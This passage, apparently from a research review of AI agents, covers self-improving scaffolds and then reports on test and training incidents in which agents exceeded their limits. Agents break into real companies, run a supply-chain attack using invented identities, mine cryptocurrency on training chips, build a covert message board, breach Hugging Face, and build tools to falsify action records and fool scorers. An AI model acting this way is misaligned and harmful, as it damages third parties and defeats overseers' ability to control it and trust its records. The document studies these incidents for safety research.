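The third row bears on Good's idea that a better machine would be better at improving machines. The score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points when the starting agent made every change, and by 30 when the improved agents made the changes. That is some evidence for a self-reinforcing gain, but the first setup cost about $10,000 and the second about $22,000, so the extra spending may explain part of the difference.

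The Polyglot scores also call for some caution. The starting agent did about equally well on the sample and the full benchmark, but the best agent scored 38.0% on the sample and 30.7% on the full benchmark. Choosing the best of many versions on a short test tends to favour one that was lucky or happened to suit those tasks. On SWE-bench, o1 also had access to the hidden tests for each failed task when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues checked the changes for signs that answers had leaked into the code and found none.

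A more recent system learns more from each failure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that a single failed task is a poor guide to what is wrong with an agent, since the failure could be an accident. Their system can compare one agent's records on two tasks to find a recurring fault. It can also compare two agents' attempts at the same task so that one can adopt what worked for the other.

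They explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a scaffold has L features, of which d are wrong, and each task needs a random k of them to be right. The chance of solving a task is then roughly

((L − d) / L)^k.

When a scaffold has 20 features, 5 of them wrong, and each task needs 4, the agent solves about 32% of tasks. Correcting one feature raises this to 41%, and correcting the last wrong one raises it from 81% to 100%. Comparing records makes the wrong features easier to find. In this model, improvement stops once the scaffold has no faults left. The researchers acknowledge that real scaffolds are more complicated. Even a perfect scaffold would leave the agent limited by its weights.

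Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Its score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on a 60-task sample of Polyglot, and from 68.3% to 78.3%, a difference of six tasks, on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. The Polyglot score reached only 74.6% without the comparison between agents and 79.7% without the comparison between tasks. The Polyglot run took about 40 hours on eight high-end chips, and the SWE-bench run took 96 hours. The researchers could do only a few repeat runs, so it is uncertain how much the results vary by chance.

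The improved agent also did better on tasks it hadn't practised. The version that developed on Polyglot scored 26.7% on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent. An agent produced by an earlier method did slightly worse than the starting agent on these tasks, so gains on one benchmark don't always carry over to another.

### Why untested skills don't help

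All the systems above recorded what had worked. Agents do much worse when they just write themselves advice. Engineers now use the word *skill* for written instructions, sometimes with small programs attached, that an agent reads before doing a certain kind of job. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents that have no skills, skills written by people, and skills they wrote themselves. In the last case, an agent writes skills for a task in one session, and a fresh copy attempts the task in another session, seeing only the finished skills.

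On one benchmark, skills written by people raised agents' success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Other results from the same benchmark show a smaller loss from self-written skills. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports a loss of 1.3 points, and the figures in *Skill∞* (2026) imply a loss of 2.6.

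*FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment tasks, offers an explanation. Its agents had to write a skill, load it and solve the task within 12 turns, so they used part of their effort on instructions that nobody had checked. Skills that agents keep, test and correct over many tasks might work better, and *Skill∞* gives some support for this. Its method automatically improves a generic skill over repeated rounds. Agents using the resulting skills solved 60.7% of tasks, compared with 56.4% using skills written by people and 45.5% using no skills.

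A larger collection of tools and skills isn't necessarily better. *SoK* reports that focused instructions helped, while exhaustive documentation did slight harm. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents did worse when they had to find the useful skills among 34,000 others. An agent that accumulates tools for long enough will need a good way to find the right one.

### What such gains are worth in years

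Improvements measured in benchmark points are hard to compare across benchmarks or with the progress developers make. Compute-equivalent gain provides a common unit, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match an improvement.

Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those benchmarks, the tools were therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a scaffold that let a model explore and learn from its mistakes was worth more than a 10-fold increase on a coding test, though it cost about 80 times as much to run. Training a model to use such additions typically cost less than 1% of the original training. People, rather than agents, designed these tools and scaffolds.

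To turn such a gain into time, suppose that developers use 5 times as much training compute each year and that better algorithms make compute 3 times as effective. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. A gain of G is worth t years of this progress, where 15^t = G, so

t = ln G / ln 15.

A 5-fold gain is therefore worth about 0.6 years, while a 20-fold gain is worth only about 1.1 years.

Both growth rates have some support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that training compute for leading models grows 4 to 5 times a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling has halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the combined growth at over 10-fold a year, or over 30-fold once improvements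 made after pre-training are included. The higher rate may be fairer here, because developers improve scaffolds as well as models.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Worth of a 5-fold gain | Worth of a 20-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 8 months | 16 months |
| 15-fold | 7 months | 13 months |
| 30-fold | 6 months | 11 months |

The result isn't very sensitive to the growth rate. A bigger problem is that a new model usually improves at many things, while a calculator improves only arithmetic, so a 20-fold gain on a mathematics test does not put the whole system a year ahead. Davidson and colleagues also had to rely on other people's experiments, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. Most of their figures are minimums, all come from models that are now several years old, and nobody knew how far the gains from different additions would add up.

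The newer experiments don't supply a reliable replacement. Liu and colleagues report that their improved Qwen agent beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on Polyglot with roughly 117 times fewer parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). That suggests a large gain on this one benchmark, but the comparison uses model size, not training compute. GPT-5's size is also an outside estimate, and Qwen3.6 is a newer model that would have done better than an older one of the same size.

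### When a better model arrives

A better model would make an agent's tools useless if they only made up for the current model's weaknesses, but if they also helped the better model, the agent's gain would last and might grow. Both Gödel machine papers tested this by putting other models into the improved scaffolds. The scores of the first model listed for each benchmark guided the search for improvements.

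| Benchmark | Model | Starting scaffold | Improved scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| Darwin, Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| Mendel, SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10.0 |
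| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% | 30.0 |

The Polyglot results for the Darwin Gödel Machine support the sceptics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with the starting scaffold than o3-mini did with the improved one, so changing the model raised the score slightly more than the whole run of self-improvement did. Almost none of the gain from self-improvement carried over to the Claude models. Their gain of about one point is weak evidence that the improvements generalise, though Zhang and colleagues interpret the results that way.

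On SWE-bench the gains did carry over, and some grew. With the starting scaffold, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower than its predecessor, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower than the lighter Flash model, which suggests that the scaffold was limiting the stronger models' scores. A developer would be unlikely to supply a new model with such a scaffold, so the agent's contribution beyond what a developer would have provided is probably smaller than these numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that their best SWE-bench agent was about level with the best open-source agent that people had designed and the benchmark's team had checked, but still behind the best commercial agents. On Polyglot, it did much better than Aider, an agent that people had been refining for over a year.

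Later models overtook the Darwin Gödel Machine's results without any self-improvement. Its best agent reached 50% on SWE-bench in 2025. In 2026, Qwen3.6 started at 68.3%, before it changed anything, and on Polyglot it started at 50.8%, compared with the earlier agent's final 30.7%. The task samples differ, and the starting scaffolds may too, so the size of the lead is uncertain. But developers' new weights appear to have raised scores more in little over a year than the earlier agent did by rewriting itself. Qwen3.6 then gained a further 10 points on SWE-bench and 42 on Polyglot from its own changes.

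SWE-bench also has flaws that affect these comparisons. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the Verified set that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. A newer model may have seen more of the answers than an older one, which would exaggerate the developer's contribution. Training exposure matters less when comparing two scaffolds that run the same model, since the model has seen the same answers both times.

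### What an agent would need to do this alone

The Gödel machines had advantages that an agent in the middle of a job would usually lack. Researchers paid for the runs and supplied hundreds of tasks with known solutions, so that each change could be scored, and a program outside the agent's control decided which versions to keep. One run cost $22,000. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, so the same money would have paid for about 3,800 ordinary attempts at a task. An agent with a few faults to repair would do better to try each of them several times than to rewrite its scaffold. Rewriting is worth the cost only when the agent, or whoever runs it, expects a very large number of similar tasks.

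Saving a working program takes far fewer resources. Voyager and SMITH saved programs as they worked, using error messages and a model's own judgement to check them. An agent that can write files and find them again has most of what it needs to do the same, and developers already give coding agents this kind of access.

Liu and colleagues warn that a faulty or malicious edit can persist in every later version of an agent. They ran their agents in isolated containers with no network access. They advise against connecting such a system to live services without a new safety review, because unintended changes could spread and be hard to reverse.

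## Agents that took resources they were not given in tests and training

SMITH installed software that nobody had asked for, but its environment allowed it to. Agents went further in several security tests and in the training of at least one model, taking passwords, accounts, computing power and access to strangers' machines.

Most of these episodes happened during *capture-the-flag* exercises, which test hacking skill. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable machine, and the agent has to break in and read it. Since the tester wants the agent to attack that machine, only what the agent takes from elsewhere counts as agent-driven growth.

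### Access left open by mistake

In an early case from 2024, OpenAI was testing o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The version tested had not yet had its final safety training. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the target machine for one exercise failed to start because of a fault in the testing system. While scanning the network for the target, the model found a control interface for the host, the computer that ran the targets. A configuration error had left this interface reachable. The model located the broken target and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the flag, and read the flag from the logs.

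The task was impossible with what OpenAI had supplied, but access to the host made it easy. That access made up for a broken test without making the model any better at hacking. A version of about the same strength solved 43.0% of high-school hacking challenges and 7.3% of professional ones, with 12 attempts at each, so o1-preview might well have failed against a working target.

OpenAI called the behaviour benign, the kind of troubleshooting it expects from a model, and said its security did not depend on the barrier the model had got past. But it also said the episode showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible.

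Open access led to much more serious results in 2026. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports unauthorised access to three organisations in six runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. An outside company had built all the exercises. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access and did not specify which systems were out of bounds, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

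Two of the models turned to the internet after losing their targets. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it got into an outsider's machine, found a password in a file, made itself an administrator and collected more passwords. It continued until it had used up its budget. The other model was an internal research model. The testing system switched off its target after 24 hours. While looking for a replacement, the model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a company's systems. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

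Claude Opus 4.7 had a working target but couldn't find the flag there. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against that target and then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It broke into the company's system, downloaded users' records, deleted an account, and continued until the system stopped responding.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest to obtain resources. According to a document in its exercise, someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain software package. No package with that name existed on PyPI, the public library of Python software, so Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious one and wait for the target to install it. This is a *supply-chain attack*, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victim will later install. To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which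 required an email address, which in turn required a phone number that cost money.

Mythos 5 tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, both without success. More than 1,300 actions after settling on the plan, it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside systems then installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of them leaked its passwords in the process, and Mythos 5 used these to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the run timed out while the model was preparing another.

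The phone number and the money were instrumental goals in Bostrom's sense, useful to Mythos 5 only as steps towards the flag. Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number even though it got into a security company's database, which shows that some ordinary resources are hard for an agent to get.

### Access given for another purpose

Agents have also misused resources that were deliberately given to them. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a coding agent built by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. During training, a firewall reported suspicious traffic from the team's servers. The team first suspected a network error or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred across training runs and coincided with periods when the agent was running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside address that could let someone bypass the firewall, and it had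 used chips reserved for training to mine cryptocurrency.

The agent was not told to take either action, and its tasks did not require them. The paper calls them "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. But the mining is hard to see as instrumental, because cryptocurrency would have helped the agent only if it could later have spent it on something useful for its task. The mining also added no computing power, since it used chips that already belonged to the training run and took them away from the developer's work. If the agent wasn't mining as a means to some goal, the mining was an unauthorised use of resources but not agent-driven growth.

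The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. These actions occurred in 10 runs (8%) and were concentrated in one model.

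| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI discovered the run because the agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on the site.

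One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. The resources an agent gains are usually lost when its run ends, but these remained available to later agents, although no developer had supplied them.

### What the gains were worth

The table compares these episodes.

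| Agent | What it took | How it got it | What happened to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Control of the host machine | An interface left open by mistake | It got the flag |
| ROME | Training chips and an outside connection | It misused the chips and opened the connection itself | The tasks needed neither |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Control of an outsider's machine | Internet left open by mistake, then a password it found | It ran out of budget |
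| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's user records | Internet left open by mistake, then a break-in | It lost access to a system that never held the flag |
| Internal research model | A company's files and cloud accounts | Internet left open by mistake, then passwords it found | It stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Online accounts and a security company's database | Internet left open by mistake, then leaked passwords | It ran out of time |
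| Claude Mythos 5, AISI's test | False identities and online accounts | Internet access that AISI had allowed | The maintainer refused its code |

Only o1-preview clearly got a solution from the resources it took. Measured by added contribution, most of the other gains were worth nothing, because the number of solved tasks stayed the same. But the agents had gained the power to read and delete real people's data. The redundancy objection does not apply to that power, because the developers had no right to grant it.

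An agent with an open internet connection has little need to escape a sealed environment, and none of the Claude models had to break out of one to get online. They did have to get past other organisations' defences, usually by simple means such as using weak or exposed passwords. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI's agents also stayed inside its sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to protect the rest of its systems.

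Estimates of how common this behaviour is vary enormously. It occurred in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found it in one run in 12. But few of Anthropic's runs probably combined an open connection with a target that the agent couldn't beat. AISI gave every agent a connection, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no further incidents as serious as the four it knew about. This is good evidence that such incidents are rare across everything its models do, but much weaker evidence about what an agent does when it is stuck and has an open connection.

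### Mistaking the internet for part of the exercise

Anthropic first said that the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation because their instructions misled them by saying there was no internet. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' own behaviour. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In its full assessment in September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

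The change of view rests partly on an experiment in which researchers showed each result from the run by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its actions. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then convinced itself that the internet it was using was not real.

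The researchers also replayed parts of the run, adding signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 settled on the malicious package. The model then said that the system might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside its permitted environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. When the researchers added a flat statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, it stopped uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to upload it.

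Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was allowed. It acted against the company in about 69% of replays, and a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

A clear rule might therefore have prevented several of these incidents, but its effect can fade during a long job. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. The model's own recent activity seemed to influence it more than the reminder did. All these replays start from a run that was already going wrong, so they don't show how often a model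 would get into such a position.

### How rewarding results can teach an agent to take things

Reinforcement learning may be one source of this behaviour. In this stage of post-training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final result, training reinforces a forbidden step in a successful attempt as much as a permitted one.

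A simple model shows how this can build up. Suppose an agent takes an extra resource in a share p of its attempts. Those attempts succeed at a rate s₁, and the others succeed at a rate s₀. If training repeats each kind of attempt in proportion to its successes, the new share p′ satisfies

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × (s₁ / s₀).

Suppose the agent starts by taking resources it was not given in 10% of attempts, and succeeds at its task 60% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't. The share of attempts in which it takes resources rises to 14% after one round of training, 20% after two, and 86% after ten. Real training methods are more complicated, but the direction is the same. This can happen even if the agent has no desire for resources at the outset, as long as it sometimes tries taking them and does better when it does.

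Under the formula, a resource that makes no difference to success leaves the share unchanged on average, and one that wastes time makes it fall. The worst case is a broken task that is impossible without the extra resource, because s₀ is then zero and every successful attempt includes taking it. A developer can subtract points for forbidden actions, but only for those that the scoring program detects.

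Some of the evidence fits this account. OpenAI reported that stronger reasoning made "reward hacking" more common in o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Reward hacking is finding an easier way to a goal than the tester intended, and it happened when tasks were loosely specified or faults had made them impossible. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles to its task.

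ROME's mining fits less well because it did not help the tasks succeed. Training can strengthen a useless step that happens to occur in successful attempts, but these chance effects should tend to cancel out over many attempts.

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common during training, so the tasks were apparently not rewarding the bias directly. Adding more tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced the bias. The search concerned how the model interpreted evidence, so it doesn't rule out that rewards for results taught the model to be reckless.

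### Does such training increase the tendency?

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this more directly in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developer has published copies saved at successive points in training. Each copy answered the same 76 prompts, which describe situations where a model might evade shutdown, copy itself, hack a system or deceive people. GPT-4o then scored each answer for how far it showed such behaviour, and the researchers counted answers that scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

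| Stage of training | Share of answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The final model showed the behaviour less than half as often as the model that had learned only from examples. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%. These results suggest that reinforcement learning does not always make models more inclined to seek resources and avoid control.

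The early rise is less certain than the later fall. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. During the first 200 steps, the rate varied between 34% and 46%, and with only 76 prompts, a single answer changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model.

Even the fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers capped the length of each answer and a reasoning model may use much of that length on its reasoning. If the later copies reasoned for longer, the cap could have cut off some answers before they reached a plan.

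The model also had no tools to act with and only had to say what it would do. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for correct answers in mathematics or programming has little reason to gather resources. There was almost nothing to take throughout such training, so p in the formula above would be close to zero and the theory predicts no increase. The study is still evidence against the idea that rewarding correct answers makes a model power-seeking in general. To test whether agents learn to take things when doing so is rewarded, researchers would need saved copies of a model trained on long tasks with tools and real opportunities to exceed its authority.

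Comparisons between finished models give mixed results. Anthropic put several models into recorded runs just before a harmful step and let each take one turn. In Mythos 5's run, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Claude Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 every time. In the internal research model's run, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did, holding back less often than the original model. The two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, were continuing another model's actions for only one turn, so these replays are not a reliable guide to what they would do in their own runs.

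Anthropic also built simulated versions of its incidents. In an exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not show how they would behave on the real internet. Still, these results are not evidence that newer models must become steadily worse.

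### Cheating at a task or seeking power

A sceptic can accept all these episodes and still doubt that they show anything like the power-seeking Omohundro described. Nearly all the agents were doing hacking exercises, often with the usual safeguards off and a task that was broken or close to impossible. They gained little, and what they gained rarely helped them. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls it "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which suggests a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

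The agents' readiness to quit supports this view, because an agent that valued access for its own sake would have had a reason to stay. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end its task. When researchers replayed the internal research model's run with a working way to quit, it always quit within four turns of losing its target.

Instrumental convergence doesn't require an agent to value power for its own sake. In Omohundro's thought experiment, a chess robot breaks into other machines to win at chess. An agent that takes a company's passwords only to get a flag in a test is a modest case of the same thing. It makes no difference to the company whether the agent was cheating at a test or seeking power. An agent with a longer task would have more time to use what it took.

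Faulty tests explain part of the behaviour, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. Faulty tests are a weaker explanation for AISI's runs, where the internet access was deliberate. AISI says some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. Ordinary workplaces also have exposed passwords, forgotten open connections, and jobs that can't be done as specified.

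Anthropic reports that in its four incidents Claude never hid evidence of its actions or tried to work with other agents. These reassurances do not extend to AISI's tests, where Mythos 5 rewrote its messages to look harmless and agents picked up accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

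## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In AISI's tests, later agents picked up accounts that an earlier one had left for them. Something similar happened on a much larger scale inside OpenAI in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

The breach is the best-documented case of agents adding to their own resources, because two long accounts of it appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report from OpenAI, summarised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

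### What OpenAI had supplied

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. Each task names a flaw in a piece of software, and the agent has to use that flaw to reach a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever answered correctly.

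About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

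OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Each had an isolated virtual computer with a command line and other programming tools, but no general internet access and no permitted way to contact other agents. All the agents could install software from the same Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran internally. Some agents had enough computing budget to work for days, far more than OpenAI's customers can buy.

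OpenAI supplied the agents' skill, persistence and computing power, and decided how many agents to run. It withheld internet access and contact between agents.

### How the attack developed

Agents had been getting around both restrictions since May, during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone could upload it. Other agents found these notes and began leaving their own. By the end of the month, some agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet, and on 26 June agents gained administrator control of it.

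A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and erased the messages in the process. It restarted the tests on 7 July.

| Date (2026) | Event |
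|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. That evening, an agent with an impossible task posts a request for help in the rebuilt store. Three hours later, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages. |
| 9 July | Agents take over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, is running. It gives them freer access to the internet. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users exposed online and posts them to the board. |
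| 11 July | The same agent gets private files from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon, another agent runs its own commands there, and hundreds join in. |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. At about 01:30, many agents stop at once, including all the main coordinators. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the agents that remain. |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alarm leads OpenAI to investigate. |
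| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and makes this public. |

Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many agents stopped on 12 July. They think an outside process probably shut the agents down, because the agents had not discussed a shared deadline.

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from their first commands on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

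### What the agents added

| Resource | What OpenAI supplied | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with other agents | None | A message board that about 1,200 agents used |
| Knowledge | The task and the agent's own work | About 63,000 messages and 5,900 files, including findings, requests and programs |
| Internet | Installation of software packages | General access to outside sites |
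| Credentials | None for outside services | Hugging Face users' credentials, then those of its production systems |
| Machines | One isolated virtual computer each | A Modal customer's program and 41 Hugging Face servers |
| Other companies' data | None | Private datasets, database records and code |

Nobody at OpenAI asked for or approved what the agents did, so this was agent-initiated growth. The agents started the attack as a group, but it is less clear how far each one acted on its own initiative. Many joined a project because another agent had assigned them to it, and they may have treated the assignment as an instruction. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission.

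The outside machines gave the agents internet access and a place to work from, but neither account suggests that any agent used them to run more copies of a model. The larger gain in computing came from pooling what OpenAI had already allotted. About ten hours after the first request for help, a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget found the board. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over the work and began giving out assignments. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to it.

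OpenAI had set aside that computing time for hundreds of separate tasks. The agents redirected it to a few shared projects, so one project could use far more than a single agent's budget.

### What this was worth on the test

OpenAI says the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". This is probably true of the attack on Hugging Face, but harder to accept for everything the agents shared.

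Within an hour of the first request for help, an agent suggested that the flags could be worked out from public information about the test, and another agent later confirmed this. The agents could now produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

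OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the nonexistent check, which led them to Hugging Face.

The attack could not have raised the score above what agents could already have reached by submitting those flags. If agents had submitted the flags for the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, the share of tasks that at least one model had passed would have risen from 78% to 100%, without the models being any better at hacking.

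| Measure | Flags worked out from public information | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved as intended | None | None known |
| Previously unsolved tasks the scorer would pass | Up to 198 | No more than the flags already allowed |
| Access to other people's systems | None | Extensive |

Neither account compares scores with and without the message board. Wijk and colleagues did not look closely at what agents submitted when their budgets ran out, and many runs ended before the agents could submit anything. OpenAI's statement about the value of the break-in is therefore a reasonable inference, but it is not based on a published measurement of everything the agents gained from one another.

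However the test is scored, the agents' reach grew far more than their score did. The redundancy objection partly applies to contact between agents, since OpenAI already gives some agents a tool for working together, but it does not apply to the credentials to Hugging Face's production systems.

### What a group could do that one agent could not

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example was gathering information about the scorer. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer treats that answer and then try again. But an agent in the group could arrange for information about the scorer to reach the others through the message board after its own run had ended. One such attempt revealed the beginning of the command that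 ran the scorer.

These experiments could ruin an agent's own chances. Coordinators looked for agents that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and urged them to volunteer. One agent with a very large budget worried about giving it up, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The group also built easier versions of many target programs but never got the test to use them. It developed tools for falsifying the record of an agent's actions, and at least 96 agents successfully tried these tools on a small scale.

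Sharing can make a group much more effective even if none of its members becomes more skilled. Suppose a project needs three discoveries, and each agent has a probability q of making any one of them. An agent working alone makes all three with probability q³. If N agents share each discovery as soon as one of them makes it, the group makes all three with probability

[1 − (1 − q)^N]³.

If q is 1 in 1,000 and N is 1,200, a lone agent succeeds one time in a billion. If all 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1 in 830,000. If they share what they find, they succeed about 34% of the time, and every agent then has the result.

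These numbers are invented, and the formula overstates the group's advantage. It assumes that the agents fail independently, but copies of the same model probably get stuck in many of the same places. It also assumes that they share perfectly, but the real agents duplicated work, interfered with one another's programs and spread mistaken theories. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

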